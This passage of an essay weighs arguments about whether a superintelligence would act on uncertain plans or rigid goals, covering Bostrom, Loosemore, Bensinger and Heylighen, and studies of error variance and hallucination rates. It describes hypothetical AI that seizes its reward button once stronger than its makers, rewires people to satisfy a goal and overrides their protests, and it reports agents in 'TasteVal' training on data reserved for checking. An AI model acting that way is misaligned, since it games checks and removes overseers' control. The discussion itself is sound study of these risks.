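That is worse than doing nothing, which gives 0. But suppose the agent can pay 1 point to find out whether the plan is good, and then carry it out only if it is. The average becomes:

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 − 1 = 5

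The best choice depends on how likely the plan is to be good.

| Chance that the plan is good | Act now | Find out first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −18.5 | −0.5 | Drop the plan |
| 60% | −2 | 5 | Find out first |
| 97% | 9.1 | 8.7 | Act now |

With these numbers, finding out first is best whenever the chance is between 10% and 95%. When the chance is 60%, even an imperfect test with a 1-point penalty is worth running if it is right more than about 64% of the time.

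An overconfident agent that believes the chance is 97% when it is really 60% will act at once and lose 2 points on average, when it could have gained 5. A superintelligence that wanted to do well by its own standards would therefore often stop and check, as Lawrence says, even if it were neither modest nor kind.

But the points measure only what the agent cares about. If the loss of 20 falls entirely on people whose welfare does not count in the agent's goals, a bad plan loses it no points. Acting now is then worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 points, while finding out first is still worth 5. The agent therefore acts without checking, although it is as uncertain as before and calculates just as well.

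### The million paperclips

Uncertainty can even keep an agent going when it should stop. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make a million paperclips. After making them, it still can't be completely certain that it has made enough, since its sensors or memory might be wrong. So it keeps making paperclips in case it has fallen short. Lawrence says this is the only mention of uncertainty he remembers from Bostrom's book.

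Suppose success is worth 100 points to this AI and there is a 1% chance that it has fallen short. Each round of counting and topping up removes nine-tenths of the remaining chance. The first round is then worth 0.9 points, the second 0.09, the third 0.009, and so on. If each round also subtracts 0.01 points, the AI stops after two rounds. If each round subtracts only a millionth of a point, it stops after six, and if rounds subtract nothing, it never stops.

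Lawrence objects that Bostrom has misapplied Cromwell's rule, a statistical maxim against giving any possibility a probability of exactly zero. The statistician Dennis Lindley, who named the rule, meant it for the beliefs one holds before seeing any evidence. This objection does little to weaken Bostrom's argument, because if an agent starts with some doubt that it has succeeded, and all its evidence could have looked the same if it had failed, the doubt will shrink but never quite vanish.

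Lawrence's hesitant agent and Bostrom's tireless one follow the same rule, which is to weigh the benefits of another step against its drawbacks. Lawrence's agent holds back because acting uses resources and might do damage that matters to its goals. Bostrom's agent carries on because its only goal is to make paperclips, so it has no other use for the steel, electricity or land. Lawrence avoids this by defining intelligence as the use of information to save energy in pursuit of a task, which makes waste unintelligent by definition. But an AI that didn't meet his definition could still be extremely good at acquiring resources such as steel.

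Which of the two cases applies therefore depends on what the agent's goals penalize. A tiny penalty for using resources is enough to stop the paperclip AI, because each round gains only a tenth as much as the one before. Its makers would still have to include a penalty for everything people mind losing. If they penalized the use of steel and electricity but forgot about land, the AI could go on using land without penalty. And if they had asked for as many paperclips as possible instead of a million, each new paperclip would be worth as much as the last, so a tiny penalty might never stop it.

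### The nanny that cannot be wrong

The AI researcher Richard Loosemore argues in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* that a superintelligence would surely notice that something had gone wrong. His main example is an AI nanny whose programmers told it to maximise human pleasure. It decides to put everyone on an intravenous drip of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in pleasure, and ignores their protests. Most people would call this plan insane if a person proposed it, and Loosemore asks why a machine that proposes it should count as superintelligent.

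He thinks that stories like this one rely on a hidden assumption, which he calls the "doctrine of logical infallibility". Under this doctrine, once the AI has reached a conclusion, it cannot consider the possibility that its own reasoning went wrong, whatever evidence anyone shows it. But an intelligent machine would know a good deal about how its reasoning can fail:

- Many of its concepts, such as "happiness", have vague edges.
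- New information may overturn what it now believes.
- Its probabilities contain errors.
- Changes to its own software may affect its conclusions in unexpected ways.
- It has to cut long searches short, and the answer may depend on where it stopped.

The nanny would then believe both that it often makes mistakes and that it must act as if it never did. Loosemore thinks no coherent system could tolerate this contradiction. He also argues that if the nanny ignores overwhelming evidence of an error now, it has probably done so since its earliest versions, and that a machine that behaved this way would never have learned enough to become dangerous.

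This argument against rigid confidence is convincing. A machine that could not revise its conclusions would be bad at science, war and business, and people could probably outwit it. Loosemore proposes a design in which many weak constraints influence every decision, so that no single instruction can override the rest. He says that human minds, of which there were about seven billion when he wrote, work this way, and that there were no working examples of a general intelligence built on strict logic. Today's language models are neural networks, so they are probably closer to the design he prefers than to the one he attacked.

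### Knowing and caring

Bensinger had already answered an earlier version of Loosemore's argument. He compared a superintelligence to a wish-granting genie that "knows, but doesn't care". The nanny may understand that its programmers did not want the drip, and may even predict their protests. But they gave it the goal of maximising pleasure rather than doing what they meant, so their disappointment does not in itself give it a reason to stop.

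People are in a similar position with natural selection. Sexual desire evolved because it led to children. Many people know this and use contraception anyway. Learning where their desires came from hasn't given them new goals or convinced them that their desires contain an error they should correct.

Doubt about facts is different from doubt about goals. An agent can learn by observing the brain that it was wrong about how much dopamine a brain needs, but no experiment can show that it was wrong to want people to have dopamine. In the discussion under Loosemore's essay, one reader suggested that he had really described "goal infallibility", since the AI could be humble about all its beliefs and still have no way to treat its goal as mistaken. Loosemore's replies came close to accepting this description. He said he had in mind a machine that sees how catastrophic its plan is and is compelled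 to go ahead. He agreed that certain planning systems would behave this way, but thought they would be too erratic to become superintelligent.

His remaining argument, about the machine's upbringing, is weaker against a machine with the wrong goal than against one with rigid confidence. A machine that ignored evidence in general would learn little, but one that ignored only complaints about its goal could still learn physics, programming and psychology as well as any other. Another critic of Bensinger's view argued that each generation of software has been better than the last both at understanding what people want and at doing it, and asked why a later generation would be superb at understanding and terrible at doing. Yudkowsky's answer is that some designs work only while the machine is weaker than its makers. An AI that wants people to press its reward button will be helpful as long as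 they control the button, but it no longer needs to be helpful once it can take the button away from them.

Programmers could try to avoid the problem by making the AI's goal refer to what people want. The nanny would then have a reason to listen to protests, because they would be evidence about its goal. In the waiting example, the AI could easily find out whether the plan was good by asking the people affected. But much depends on how the goal is worded. Yudkowsky warned that an AI told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains until they were satisfied. Loosemore replied that a machine whose job was to check with its programmers before acting would have asked them about the rewiring too. Yudkowsky is right about an AI told to "make us approve as much as possible", and Loosemore is right about one told to "do nothing drastic until we have agreed to it".

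Bensinger would say that this only moves the difficulty to writing the instruction, because programmers have to write it while the AI is still too simple to understand what they mean, and they can't ask the finished superintelligence to improve the wording. This was a strong point about goals that programmers write by hand. It is less decisive for language models, which already understand much of what people mean before developers train them to behave in a particular way. Developers can use that understanding in training, though they still have to make the model act on it.

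### One goal in an open world

Bensinger's reply relies on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. "Orthogonal" here means independent, as directions at right angles are in geometry. The thesis is about which combinations are possible, not which goals engineers are likely to produce or how often a powerful machine would end up with a bizarre one.

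Heylighen argues that the separation makes sense in mathematical models but not in real minds. An agent can't examine everything, just as his paperclip-making AI could never finish its list of obstacles, so it has to decide what is worth thinking about before it can choose an action. Organisms use their values to pick out what is relevant. A person walking through a wood may be thinking about lunch until a twig cracks nearby, and then fear changes what they notice as well as what they do.

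These values often conflict. Someone on a diet may eat freely when hungry and remember the diet only when less hungry. Heylighen considers this inconsistency useful, because competing values limit each other and different ones can guide behavior as circumstances change. An AI that cared only about paperclips would lack both the filter and these limits. He thinks language models have picked up both from human writing. He argues that a model asked to design a paperclip factory will not propose using human bodies as raw material, because nothing people write makes that a plausible next step.

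Chess is an awkward example for this argument because it shows that an agent with many competing values can still have one fixed goal behind them. A traditional chess program has many local values: a queen is worth about nine pawns, a rook about five, and an exposed king is bad. The program uses these values to decide which moves to examine, and they constantly conflict. Yet they all serve the goal of winning, and the program will give up its queen if that leads to checkmate.

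Engineers can quickly test a chess program's local values by changing the worth of a rook slightly, playing thousands of games and counting the wins. No such quick test exists for an agent in the open world, where the task might be a career in politics. An AI for the open world therefore has to get most of its sense of relevance elsewhere, and human writing is the obvious source. Heylighen has thus given a good reason to expect that such an AI would start with something like human values.

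Heylighen has given less reason to expect that it would keep them. Companies go on to train their models for high scores, and models with a thoroughly human education still exploit loopholes. The agents in *TasteVal*, for example, trained on data that the rules had reserved for checking. Heylighen also warns about AI systems that could copy themselves without having to be useful to anyone. The versions that spread most would become the most common, and their values might conflict with people's.

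Goals that can change are not necessarily safer than fixed ones. Another reader in the discussion of Loosemore's essay pointed out that if an AI keeps rewriting its own goals, nobody can predict what they will be after many revisions. The nomads in the desert would want a ruler who could change course when they objected, but not one whose aims drifted at random.

### Scattered errors

Current models give some evidence about which kinds of rigidity a machine is likely to have. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked whether models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by behaving inconsistently. They divided each model's errors into bias, the consistent part, and variance, the inconsistent part. To do this, they usually gave the same model the same task at least 30 times and compared the results, rather than retraining the model on different data.

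Suppose two robots are meant to stop on a line. Robot A always stops 3 centimetres past it. Robot B stops 3 centimetres short half the time and 3 centimetres past it the other half. Both have an average squared error of 9, which is all bias for robot A and all variance for robot B. Hägele and colleagues call the share of this error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0% for robot A and 100% for robot B.

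The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI models and the Chinese Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, among other things. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more their errors were due to variance. This was partly because the models spent longer on harder questions. But even among attempts at the same question, the longer ones varied more than the shorter ones, though they were about equally accurate. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, it gave a different response almost every time.

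Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were more systematic on easy questions and tended to be more scattered on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning that they learned the right direction sooner than they learned to follow it consistently.

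Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This is evidence against the idea that a machine would rigidly pursue an absurd goal, at least for models like these. But variance can make up a larger share of a model's error without increasing. If a model's squared bias falls from 8 to 1 and its variance from 2 to 1, its error-incoherence rises from 20% to 50%, even though its behaviour has become steadier.

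Scattered errors are also easier to remove. When the researchers averaged up to 32 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers and the bias stayed the same. For example, if a model's error consists of 9 points of squared bias and 9 of variance, averaging nine answers reduces the variance to 1 and leaves the squared bias at 9. A superintelligence that could think a problem through many times might therefore be left with mostly systematic errors. As Hägele and colleagues note, it could not do the same with many actions in the world, because they cannot be undone.

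The study also gives little evidence about machines with the wrong goal. Its main measurements needed tasks with known right answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe that the models had not been trained to aim for anything else. They worry that if developers specify a goal badly, the resulting bias would come to account for most of the remaining error as models became more capable and their other errors disappeared. The AI nanny would be an example, since it would pursue the wrong goal very competently and its errors would therefore be perfectly consistent.

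### Admitting ignorance

Inconsistent answers are not the same as open-minded ones, since a model can give a different answer each time and sound certain of all of them. A more direct test of confidence is Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from a company that compares AI models. It consists of 3,000 factual questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, and a model may decline to answer. The "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right:

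hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined)

A model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, answers 30 incorrectly and declines 10 has a rate of 30/40, or 75%. The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining when it lacks the right one, which is roughly the opposite of suspending judgement.

The rates vary widely. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 92% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, both at maximum effort. Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest rates that autumn, at 4% on some settings. The next lowest was 8%, from LFM3-1.7B, a much smaller model. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best overall score, 67 on a scale from −100 to 100, and answered 79% of the questions correctly. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so Fable must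 have answered about 12% wrong, more than half of the 21% it didn't get right.

Knowing a great deal and admitting ignorance are evidently separate skills. The low rates also call for some caution, because a model could achieve 0% by refusing to answer every question. But the overall score penalises wrong answers without rewarding refusals, and models' overall scores have improved a lot. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that even the best models scored only slightly above zero, which means they were wrong nearly as often as they were right. The company has since removed questions that had become too easy, so the real improvement is probably larger than the increase in scores.

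How a test is scored may explain some of the bluffing. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of guessing an answer correctly. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer earns 0, guessing is worth 0.2 points on average and declining is worth 0, so the model should guess. If a wrong answer loses 1 point, guessing is worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points on average, so the model should decline, even though it is no more unsure than before. Training that never penalises wrong answers will teach the model to sound confident, just as an agent whose goals leave out other people's losses will act without checking.

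Today's rates are therefore a risky basis for predicting a superintelligence's confidence. They fell by almost half between two OpenAI models and differ more between companies than between large and small models, which suggests that they reflect training choices more than any law about intelligence. Recalling facts is also very different from deciding whether to carry out a plan. A superintelligence would probably know when it was guessing, since it would be better than people at judging what it knows, but it might still guess if there were no penalty for being wrong.
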